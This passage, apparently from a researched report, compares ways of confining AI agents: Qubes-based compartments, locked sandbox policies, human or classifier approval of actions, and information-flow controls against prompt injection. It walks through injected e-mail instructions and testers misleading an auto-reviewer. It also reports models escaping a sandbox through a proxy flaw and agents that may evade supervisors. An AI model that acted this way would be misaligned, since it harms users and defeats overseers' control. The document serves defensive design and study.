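Both properties therefore hold after n + 1 commands, and so after any number of them. The developer's banking qube was not in S₀ and the agent did not create it, so it never enters S and no command can act on it. This argument does not depend on the agent's intelligence or motives.

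The argument rests on four assumptions, and each can fail in practice.

The programs in dom0 must be correct, including the ones that come with Qubes. *Qubes Security Bulletin 118* (Qubes OS, August 2026) describes a flaw in dom0's own file-copying tool. If a user copied a file from dom0 to a compromised qube, that qube could run a command of the attacker's choice in dom0. An attacker who can run commands in dom0 can ignore the tags.

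The induction assumes that qubes are separate, which requires a sound hypervisor. *Qubes Security Bulletin 116* (2026) covered four Xen security advisories published on a single day in July.

The operator must also tag the right qubes. The second property prevents tagged qubes from depending on untagged ones, but the operator has to prevent untagged qubes from depending on tagged ones. Suppose the developer tags the template that all her qubes share, because the agent needs it. The agent has root access in tagged qubes, so it can alter the programs in that template, and her banking qube will run the altered programs the next time it starts. The agent could not have created this dependence, since it cannot change the banking qube's settings, but the developer created it by tagging the template. She would create a similar dependence if she routed an untagged qube's traffic through the agent's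 router. She needs a separate template and a separate router for S, with nothing outside S relying on either.

Finally, there must be no other channel. The induction covers only administrative commands. It does not cover traffic over the router's connection to the outside, where a service might use its own authority on the agent's behalf. It also does not cover permissions that mcp-control has for other reasons, or information that one qube can infer from another's use of the processor. Even the ordinary Qubes copying tool can move files out of S. If no destination is named, it opens a dialog where the operator chooses one, and she can choose an untagged qube.

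### Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's undecidability result

A theorem seems to rule out this kind of proof. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system of access rules, whether a given right might eventually reach someone who should not have it.

Their model uses a table of subjects, objects and rights like Anderson's. A system also has a finite list of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a series of basic operations. The six basic operations are entering a right in a cell, deleting one, creating a subject, destroying a subject, creating an object and destroying an object. The starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands ever enters that right in a cell that lacked it.

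The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along an endless tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time according to a fixed list of rules. Harrison and colleagues represented each cell of the tape as a subject that "owns" the next one. A right the subject holds over itself stands for the symbol in that cell, and another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each rule of the machine becomes one or two commands. To extend the tape, a command creates another subject.

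In this system, one right appears in the table only if the Turing machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always tell whether a right will leak could therefore tell whether any Turing machine will finish, which mathematicians already knew to be impossible.

The theorem concerns a single method for all systems, and Harrison and colleagues stressed that it leaves room for proofs about individual ones. They gave one such result themselves. If every command performs only one basic operation, an algorithm can decide safety, because the shortest route to a leak has a limited length. With g rights, |S₀| subjects and |O₀| objects at the start (here S₀ is their set of subjects, and every subject also counts as an object), the number of commands needed to set up the leak is at most

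g(|S₀| + 1)(|O₀| + 1) + 1

With four rights, two subjects and no other objects, this length is 4 × 3 × 3 + 1 = 37. A computer can in principle try every sequence up to that length. But the researchers called such systems "not terribly realistic", and qubes-mcp is not one of them, because a single request both creates a qube and tags it.

The theorem does not apply to qubes-mcp because of what each command does. The short list of commands can't be the whole reason, because Harrison and colleagues also pointed out that the question is undecidable even for one fixed system that imitates a universal Turing machine, and that system's list of commands is finite too. In the terms of their table, the agent has the right "manage" over a qube when that qube has the tag. Only the commands that create a qube enter "manage" anywhere, and they enter it in the new qube's column. The cell for the agent and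 the existing banking qube therefore stays empty whatever else happens, and nobody has to trace sequences of commands to confirm it.

When the list of commands is short and fixed, it is practical for a person to check that every command has this property. Other special cases are even easier. *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer-security textbook, mentions a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, for which the time needed to decide safety grows in proportion to the system's size.

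The check has to be repeated whenever the list of dom0 services grows. Schose counted nine on 25 May 2026 and eleven on 31 May, and either new service could in principle have broken the induction. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) lists agents' ability to call new tools while running as one of the protocol's risks. In qubes-mcp, a new tool on the MCP server gives the agent no more power over other qubes unless someone also adds a service or a rule in dom0.

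Another proposal for Qubes shows how a short list of actions can fail to confine an agent. *A Reasonably Secure Agentic System* puts an agent in its own qube and lets it request a handful of actions, such as opening a web page or installing an application, through a script in dom0. But the actions target the user's existing work and personal qubes, and the script checks that the target's name contains only permitted characters without checking that the qube belongs to an allowed set. Protecting those qubes then depends on approval prompts, which the design requires for changes but not for status checks. Another forum user objected that reading is not automatically safe either, since the agent might read a password file.

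### Weaknesses that the author and a Qubes developer identify

Schose acknowledges that the work is preliminary. The claim that the stages up to the end of May work as intended is based on Schose's own tests. Schose designed the boundaries, but an AI system helped write the code. Schose also reports having no conventional engineering credentials and expects reviewers to find mistakes. Mistakes matter more here than in an ordinary program because the wrappers run in dom0 and are part of the trusted computing base.

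Schose (2026), in *qubes-mcp design review*, asked the Qubes developers' mailing list five questions. Marek Marczykowski-Górecki, a Qubes developer, called the idea interesting and thought that Qubes could already do part of the work. Ordinary policy rules can allow commands such as listing and starting only on tagged qubes, and a built-in feature can automatically tag every qube that mcp-control creates. Using these features would leave less new code to trust. He confirmed that restricting the network setting to certain values still requires a wrapper or a similar addition. He saw no need to duplicate a whole chain of network qubes if all the agent's traffic is to take the same route.

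Marczykowski-Górecki was less sure about the "not found" replies. Dom0 needs one check to reject a name that does not exist but two to reject an untagged qube, so the reply for an untagged qube should take slightly longer. He doubted that anyone could easily remove the difference and did not know whether an agent could measure it in practice. If it can, it may learn that a qube with a certain name exists, but it still can't do anything to that qube, so the induction would still hold.

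Schose also asked Qubes users about a possible race condition, an error that depends on two things happening in an unlucky order. When the agent requests a disposable, dom0 creates the qube and then tags it, so the qube briefly exists without a tag. Schose believes this is harmless because dom0 withholds the qube's name until the tag is in place and lists only tagged qubes. That seems plausible, and the agent at least cannot command an untagged qube. Schose asked for confirmation from someone who had secured similar code, but Marczykowski-Górecki answered other questions in his reply and did not settle this one. His suggestion of automatic tagging might make the question unnecessary.

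In testing, the policy had also blocked the agent from deleting a disposable that had the tag, so Schose moved starting, stopping and deleting into a wrapper that does its own tag check. Marczykowski-Górecki suspected that either the disposable had already deleted itself or Schose had found a bug in Qubes. The policy failed safely, but the workaround added code to dom0.

Inside S, the agent has few restrictions. It has root access in every tagged qube. Qubes normally asks the user before one qube copies a file to another, but qubes-mcp turns off this prompt for copies within S. Marczykowski-Górecki saw no technical obstacle, but asked whether Schose wanted to allow copying between any two of the agent's qubes rather than only to and from mcp-control. In the current design, an attacker who takes over the agent can move material among all its qubes without anyone noticing. A developer with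 two clients would therefore gain little by keeping each client's work in its own qube within the same S. She would need a separate tag and agent for each client, with matching rules.

The router has a similar weakness because the agent can change the firewall rules on it. Schose therefore deliberately left out a list of permitted sites, which would fail Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof. The only firm limit is the operator's choice of onward connection, and it is coarse. If she picks the ordinary firewall qube and sets no limits there, the agent can contact any site on the internet. Schose asked whether dom0 should enforce a minimum set of rules. An operator who wants a list of permitted sites now could put it on an untagged qube further along, which the agent cannot access.

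Marczykowski-Górecki's main reservation was about letting current models change a system unsupervised. He would be "_very_ careful" about this because they often delete important data by mistake. He wrote that keeping sensitive qubes out of S is a fair answer, but that people will want the agent to work on their real qubes, not empty mock-ups. Once they tag a real qube, the induction no longer protects it, so the size of S is a separate decision. He suggested asking the user to confirm destructive actions, or having the model write a script for the user to review before it runs, but noted that a proper review takes knowledge and time that the user may lack.

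### Fixing the rules when the sandbox starts

A simpler approach is to stop anyone from changing the rules while the agent runs. NVIDIA's OpenShell, one of the products in Red Hat's test, does this for some rules but not others. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the operator writes a policy that lists the folders the agent may read or change, the user account it runs under and the network addresses it may contact. OpenShell locks the file and account rules when it creates the sandbox, so the operator can change them only by destroying the sandbox and creating another.

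OpenShell enforces the file rules with Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, so the agent can't reach any path that the policy leaves out. OpenShell also refuses to run the agent as root. Proving that the agent can't widen its scope is almost trivial compared with qubes-mcp, because no command changes the list of files. But OpenShell is less flexible, because a user who forgot a folder has to start again, while an agent in qubes-mcp can build itself a new machine halfway through a job.

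NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate an AI agent* (2026), a marketing page, calls this the strongest available way to separate an agent from the host's files. It is strong against an agent that tries to rewrite its own policy, but it did not stop Red Hat's kernel attack. Locking a policy also locks in any mistake in it. The documentation warns that a single missing path could make all the Landlock rules fail, leaving the agent with no file restrictions. OpenShell avoids this for its standard folders by skipping any that do not exist. For folders the operator adds, she can choose a strict setting that keeps the sandbox from starting if a path is missing, which is closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

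The operator can, however, change the network rules while the agent runs. When the agent tries to contact an address that is not on the list, OpenShell blocks the attempt and shows the operator the address and the program that tried to reach it. If she approves, according to NVIDIA, OpenShell adds the address to the policy for the rest of the session. The agent still cannot widen its own scope, but its blocked attempts can lead the operator to widen it, and each approval also allows every later request that the new rule covers. Removing an address may not take effect at once, because a new rule applies to the next connection or web request but does not interrupt certain kinds of connection that are already open.

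### Grading sandboxes by who can alter the rules

These differences suggest a way to compare products. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a proposal open to corrections, scores sandboxes on seven layers: isolation of the agent's computing, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and monitoring. A product gets a strength from 0 to 4 on each layer, and the scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the grades largely by who can bypass or change the limit.

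| Strength | Who can get around the limit or change it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone, because there is no limit |
| 1 | The agent, which can ignore it or opt out |
| 2 | The operator, from outside the sandbox |
| 3 | Nobody during the session, because the kernel enforces it irreversibly |
| 4 | Nobody inside, because hardware enforces the separation or the resource is absent |

By these definitions, OpenShell's file rules would score 3 and its network rules 2. The virtual machines in qubes-mcp would score 4 for isolation, but the tags look like a 2, since the operator can change them from dom0 at any time. A 2 and a 3 are equally good at stopping an agent from widening its own scope. But if an attacker can deceive the operator or take over the tools she uses to change the rules, a rule she cannot relax is safer.

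The grade also combines whether an agent can change its limit with how hard the limit is to break, and an agent can sometimes break a limit it cannot change. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, tries to grade the sandbox from which OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026 before breaching Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The article gives the network layer a 2 because the only approved way out ran through a single proxy, a program that relays traffic. The models got out through a flaw in the proxy, although nobody had given them the power to change its rules. The companies had not published enough to grade most of the other layers with confidence.

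The article also notes that the taxonomy has no grade for what an operator can do once containment has failed, such as shutting the agent down or replacing stolen keys. The taxonomy grades the quality of a product's logs, but not how quickly a warning reaches a person.

The published scores are provisional, since the guide treats any score based only on documentation and source code as preliminary. It recommends testing claims of strength 3 or more on a running sandbox. At publication, none of the 26 products scored covered all seven layers. E2B, which runs agents in Firecracker microVMs, scored 4 for isolation but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read any secrets that the operator supplies as ordinary settings. The taxonomy recommends combining products and taking the higher score on each layer. This assumes that neither product weakens the other, which an operator would have to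 test. For example, a credential tool that needs an opening in the microVM's boundary could lower the microVM's isolation score.

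## The case for human approval of each action

An agent in a sandbox with the top grade on every layer could still destroy something a developer needs. Suppose her disk is nearly full and she asks the agent to delete files the project no longer uses. One folder, "output", holds files the build program can recreate in minutes. Another, "recordings", holds the only copy of measurements from a customer's machine. Deleting either folder takes the same permission to write to the project, so a hypervisor can't distinguish the two deletions, but she can tell immediately which one is part of the job. Supporters of per-action approval would show her each proposed action and wait for her answer.

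### What a person adds

The developer could have made the recordings read-only in advance, but she would have had to think of it before the agent started, along with everything else that might go wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of problem, in which people make errors when they translate their needs into permissions. With approval, she judges each specific proposal when it comes up and can use facts she never wrote down, such as that the customer has since scrapped the machine.

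The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from other countries, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to patch every computer and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

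This example gives approval only limited support, because narrower permissions would also have prevented the harm. Installing patches does not require deleting logs, and the agencies separately recommend denying agents write access to logs. Approval also helps only if the reviewer is someone other than the insider, who would approve the request. Approval has a clearer advantage over narrower permissions when the task needs the same permission that could cause the damage, as with the two folders.

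Approval also comes before the action, which matters most when nobody can undo it. Suppose the developer takes 20 seconds to read a request and would lose two working days, or 57,600 seconds, to a mistake. Her review is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 1 in 2,900 chance (20/57,600) of preventing that mistake. If she could undo the mistake in a minute, the chance would have to be above 1 in 3 (20/60). This calculation assumes that she reads the hundredth request as carefully as the first, which is doubtful, but it explains why many people would reserve approval for irreversible actions.

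The other main argument is that approval helps establish responsibility. The agencies describe several agents that jointly approve a payment or update a record and get it wrong. One agent planned the work, another retrieved information and a third acted on it, so it is hard to tell which caused the error. An approval step puts a named person at a known point in that chain and can leave a record of what that person allowed.

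But this is fair to her only if she could understand the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, reports that some users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences. The record then shows who clicked, but that person may have had little real chance to prevent the harm.

### How coding agents ask for permission

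Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several modes for its coding agent, Claude Code. Manual mode is the closest to per-action approval. In this mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, but it can read the project's files and run commands that change nothing without approval. When it stops, the user can allow the action once, allow it for longer or refuse it.

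Standing approval for an action is convenient but risky, because it also covers later actions the user has not seen. Anthropic therefore offers it only when the prompt can show everything the approval would permit. Users can also write their own rules. An "allow" rule lets matching actions run, an "ask" rule forces a prompt, and a "deny" rule blocks the action in every mode. In Manual mode with nobody present, Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance. This refusal matches Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

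The rules can weaken the arrangement considerably. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed their agent, Codex, to run every command beginning with "python". Python is a programming language, so the rule covers almost any program the agent can write. One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox or approvals. NVIDIA's red team rejects lasting permission for actions that would break the sandbox's limits and wants users to approve each one separately.

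### Which actions should need approval

An operator can require approval for every action, only for irreversible ones, or only for actions that would cross the compartment's boundary. The choice makes a large difference to the developer's job:

| Proposed action | Approve everything | Approve irreversible actions | Approve boundary crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file that has a saved earlier version | Asks | Runs | Runs |
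| Delete the only copy of the recordings | Asks | Asks | Runs |
| Fetch documentation from a site not on the permitted list | Asks | Usually runs | Asks |
| Send the recordings to an outside address | Asks | Asks | Asks |

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can by default read files, edit them and run commands in the project folder, but has to ask before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Asking only at this boundary removes most of the interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have needed a person's approval. They caution that the proportions depend on the work and the settings.

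The recordings are inside the project folder, so this arrangement would not protect them. OpenAI reduces the problem by making the folder that stores the project's saved history read-only. The agent can't erase earlier versions of the developer's files, so she can recover from a bad edit. But she can't recover the recordings this way if she never added them to that history.

Asking only about irreversible actions would protect the recordings, but someone has to decide which actions are irreversible, and that is not always obvious. Even a request for a page of documentation can leak a stolen password in its web address, and the leak can't be undone. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend classifying actions by likely impact and reversibility, and having the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when to ask. Their examples of actions that need human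 approval are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. An operator who followed this list would require approval for irreversible actions and for many boundary crossings.

Approval can also cover a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes changes, but normally cannot edit the source until the user approves the plan. The user can then approve each edit separately or let the work proceed. A plan is easier to check against the user's goal than a series of commands, but it may omit a consequential action, such as a deletion.

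### When a second model reviews the action

NVIDIA's red team calls manual approval the most common way to manage the risk of prompt injection, but in recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start by default in auto mode instead of Manual mode. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Codex has a similar option called Auto-review, but by default Codex sends requests to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the option changes only the reviewer, and the agent keeps the same sandbox and the same network and file limits.

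Anthropic's classifier blocks many actions by default, including irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session and releasing software to customers. Most edits in the project folder run without its review. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. Claude Code leaves the results of tool calls out of its own requests to the classifier, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot manipulate the classifier directly.

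The classifier also considers what the user has said. If she writes "don't push", the classifier blocks uploads of the agent's changes that it would otherwise allow. To lift a block on overwriting a project's shared history, she has to name the branch, or line of work, that the agent may overwrite. The classifier rereads these instructions from the conversation each time, so a limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user for approval.

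Only part of the argument for human approval applies to these systems. A second model can compare an action with the user's written request, but if she never mentioned that the recordings are the only copy, it cannot take that into account. Somebody is still responsible for having turned the reviewer on, but no person has judged the particular deletion. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they do not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent. Christodorescu and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the boundary now depends on a language model's answer.

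Trębacz and colleagues defend Auto-review mainly by comparing it with what users do when approvals annoy them, which is to turn off both the sandbox and the prompts. Keeping the sandbox on with an imperfect reviewer is better than that.

### What laws and security agencies ask for

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

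None of this generally requires a person to approve each action. The closest requirement in the article applies to certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. The organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

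A provider could therefore meet much of Article 14 by monitoring the system and having a way to stop it. The case for prior approval is stronger for irreversible actions, because stopping the system does little good once the recordings are gone and nobody can reverse the output. This is an inference from the article, which does not state it explicitly.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For high-risk systems embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the Council statement in *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The developer's coding agent probably falls outside these rules,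 because the European Commission classes the vast majority of AI systems used in the EU as minimal or no risk. An agent that screened job applicants could be subject to them.

How the Act applies to agents is still unsettled, and the European Commission describes its thinking on regulating them as preliminary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful results) may lead an agent to evade the people supervising it. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and working conditions, which also cause the bias.

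The security agencies' guidance is closer to per-action approval, though it is not legally binding. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance on 1 May, having written it with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend that a human approve every high-impact action before an agent takes it. They would accept agreement among several agents when the stakes are moderate, but want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. They also recommend least privilege, isolation, and using agents only for low-risk tasks, so they do not treat approval as a substitute for limits on what agents can reach.

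The guidance points organisations to general NIST documents, including the AI Risk Management Framework, *Zero Trust Architecture* and the Secure Software Development Framework. The agencies also recommend verifying identity and authorisation for every request through a central system. This also checks each action, but software does the checking by looking up who may do what. It can establish that an agent is permitted to delete the recordings, but not whether deleting them is a good idea.

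### Approval leaves the agent's reach unchanged

In its documentation, Anthropic distinguishes permission modes, which determine whether the agent asks before acting, from the sandbox and any outer boundary, which determine what the action can reach once it runs. An operator can use either control without the other.

If the developer runs the agent directly on her laptop and approves every command herself, the agent can access everything she can. If she approves a request to run the tests, and one of the tests loads a malicious package, that package can read her saved passwords and the keys to the company's servers. The single line she approved may start thousands of operations that don't appear in any approval prompt. If the agent ran in a guest that contained only the project, the same mistake would not expose those passwords and keys to the package.

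If she relies only on the guest's isolation, nobody judges what the agent does inside it. The agent can delete the recordings without asking, because the deletion stays within the compartment.

Asking the user before an action crosses the sandbox boundary combines isolation with human approval, but each approval makes an exception to the isolation. When a Codex user approves a command that needs to leave the sandbox, the command runs with access the sandbox would have denied, so how much protection remains depends on that one decision.

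NVIDIA's red team would limit what users can approve. Under its scheme, an organisation blocks access to critical files outside the project, and no user can override the block. The agent works freely in the project folder, and a few specific operations elsewhere are always permitted. Everything else needs case-by-case approval. Even with approval, the agent may not change its own configuration files in the project folder, because changes could later cause code to run outside the sandbox. The user must edit those files by hand.

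OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar policy for its own staff's network access. The policy permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. A user who approves in a hurry can still let the agent contact a bad site that nobody had listed, but the user is not the only safeguard. Neither company's scheme would protect the recordings, because both let the agent delete ordinary files in the project folder without asking.

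## The case for controlling data flow and delegated authority

Suppose the developer also lets her agent handle her e-mail. The agent reaches the messages on her mail provider's server with a token, a string of characters that the server accepts in place of her password. Putting the agent in a guest does not change what the token allows, so the agent can still read years of correspondence with customers and send messages in her name.

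Some researchers conclude that machine boundaries are too coarse. They would put controls on the accounts, tokens and data that people have given an agent, because its power comes mostly from those. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorized. A mail server, for example, can check only that the agent's token is genuine.

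### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction to collect the data and send it. If any one is missing, the theft fails. A single e-mail tool can supply all three, because anyone can write to the developer, her mailbox is private, and the agent can send replies.

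Willison points out that a tool can leak data in ways that are easy to overlook, such as loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click. He is also suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". He advises people who connect tools from different sources never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

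Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers attackers who want to do damage rather than steal data. An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval.

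The developer could comply with Meta's rule by letting the agent read only messages from people she trusts, or by letting it write only to trusted recipients unless she has checked the draft. Either restriction would prevent the agent from answering new customers by itself. The rule also allows an agent to switch between pairs of properties during a session. It could browse the web without any private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens the company's internal systems. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

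The rule is also blunt, since one message from a stranger affects what the agent may do for the rest of the session. Several research systems instead let an agent have all three properties but control which data can influence which actions.

### An injected instruction in a CaMeL-style system

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best known of these. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it after two and a half years of what he considered alarmingly little progress. He has a stake in the design, because it builds on his 2023 proposal to split an agent between two language models.

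*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a planner model that turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter also tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it.

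Suppose the developer writes, "Send the test report to the address in this morning's e-mail from the customer." The e-mail contains an address, but it also quotes a stranger's instruction to send the report and a copy of the inbox to a different address.

1. The planner writes a program that fetches the e-mail, asks the quarantined model for the address and sends the report there. It has not seen the e-mail, so the stranger's text cannot affect the program.
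2. The interpreter fetches the e-mail and tags its text as coming from outside.
3. The quarantined model reads the text and, in the worst case, follows it. It cannot send the inbox anywhere, because it has no tools and the program has no step that sends the inbox. But it can return the stranger's address instead of the customer's.
4. The interpreter prepares to send the report to that address. A policy, which is also ordinary software, checks the tags first. Only the developer, her colleagues and the customer may read the report, so the policy refuses the call.

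The instruction's demand for the inbox therefore never becomes a tool call, while the false address gets as far as the check before sending, which stops it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) demonstrates the tagging in a similar example, where an address keeps its untrusted label after the quarantined model extracts it from an e-mail.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes both results. An injection cannot add a call to the plan, and in a sample plan with CaMeL-style tags, the forbidden message is not sent, whatever the quarantined model returns. But a refusal can leak information about the secret data if the attacker sees the contents of the refused request. Seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless. The "not found" replies in qubes-mcp address much the same problem.

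The check before sending is only as good as its policy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked CaMeL to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL planned the right steps, but an attacker who had tampered with the message got access instead. A rule that accepted IDs only from the owner would have prevented this. It would also have refused the owner's genuine request, because she had told the agent to take the ID from the message.

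### Labels for secret and untrusted data

CaMeL's planner has to commit to a plan before it sees any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner see some of them. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as programs copy and combine it. FIDES uses an integrity label, which marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read the data.

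If the agent derives z from x and y, then z is trusted only if both x and y are. Its readers are the people who may read both:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the customer, the developer and Priya may read the test report, while the accountant, the developer and Priya may read a price list. Only the developer and Priya may then read a summary of both documents. The agent can send the summary to Priya, but a policy stops it from sending the summary to the customer, even if the summary contains no prices.

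Costa and colleagues use two basic policies. One permits a consequential tool call only if no untrusted data influenced it. The other permits the agent to send data only to people who may read it. An operator can require both or, for some tools, accept either. Accepting either lets a user send private data to someone not already permitted to read it, because the decision came from her rather than from untrusted data.

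An ordinary agent would soon become useless under these policies, because everything it did after reading one untrusted e-mail would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables, which the planner can pass to a tool or a quarantined model without reading their contents. If the planner does read them, its later actions count as untrusted.

Some tasks require the planner to know a little about the untrusted content. For example, if the developer asks the agent to schedule a meeting if anyone has requested one, the quarantined model can be restricted to answering "yes" or "no". The planner sees that answer but not the meeting details, which go to the calendar tool. Costa and colleagues argue that a yes or no is very unlikely to carry a working prompt injection, so a policy can make an exception for it. An attacker could still get a false meeting added to the calendar.

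FIDES tracks direct copying of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent opens a public support ticket only when a private e-mail mentions a security breach, the ticket reveals the breach even if its text is harmless. Preventing such leaks would mean blocking almost every public action after the agent has read anything secret, which the researchers considered too restrictive.

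### Permissions for one task at a time

Another approach controls tool calls without tracking every value. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each call against rules about tools and their arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This addresses Christodorescu and colleagues' worry about changing a policy partway through a conversation.

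In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that e-mail. The list asks for a summary of recent e-mails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes rules that allow reading mail and posting to Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the recent e-mails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, and a deceived model might propose a rule that allows sending e-mail.

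Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether each change would allow anything new. The limit on Slack names only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically. The other two changes add permissions and need approval. An attacker who deceives the policy model therefore cannot widen the agent's permissions without somebody's consent. But the useful request and the malicious one reach the approver the same way, so the approver still has to tell them apart.

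Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control. An administrator sets rules based on labels, and programs cannot change the rules that govern them. SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive the action is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether it handles personal data. It also graphs how information moves during a task. One rule blocks any path from an unfiltered outside source to a tool that writes or runs something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another blocks e-mail after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. Because the rules apply to whole paths, they also catch an agent that acts through a more powerful one.

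Unlike Progent, SEAgent allows an action if no rule matches, so it lacks Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

An agent can also keep its permission to send messages after it no longer needs it. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes a design that allows an action only if it serves an unfinished part of the task, has evidence for its arguments and fits within the remaining budget. Under this design, an agent asked to send one report could not send a second.

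### Attacks blocked and tasks completed

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack. The version Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. WASP is a similar benchmark for agents that use websites, and ASB is another collection of attacks on agents.

| System and benchmark | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it |
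|---|---|---|
| FIDES, AgentDojo | 152 attacks | 0 |
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| SEAgent, AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0% |
| Prudentia (an extension of FIDES), WASP | 14.6% to 61.1%, depending on the model and website | 0% |

These are the developers' own results, and some are less informative than they look. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This is a fair test of enforcement, but an operator won't have a list of future attacks. Shi and colleagues got their 1.0% with every request for new permissions automatically approved, which they chose as a worst case. The figure therefore depends on how well the policy model resisted deception and provides little evidence about the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

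Tests against attackers who adapt to the defence are rarer. *guardscope* (2026) counts only one published test of this kind for a policy-based monitor. It used a single attack template against Progent, which withstood the attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which covers authority that agents delegate to one another, reports a harsher test in which the researchers inserted the attacker's tool calls directly, as if the model had been completely taken over. Of 609 attacks, 18 (3.0%) succeeded.

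The main drawback is that the agent can no longer complete some tasks. In the FIDES tests, an ordinary agent without checks completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, and FIDES with checks completed 52.5%. Many of those tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

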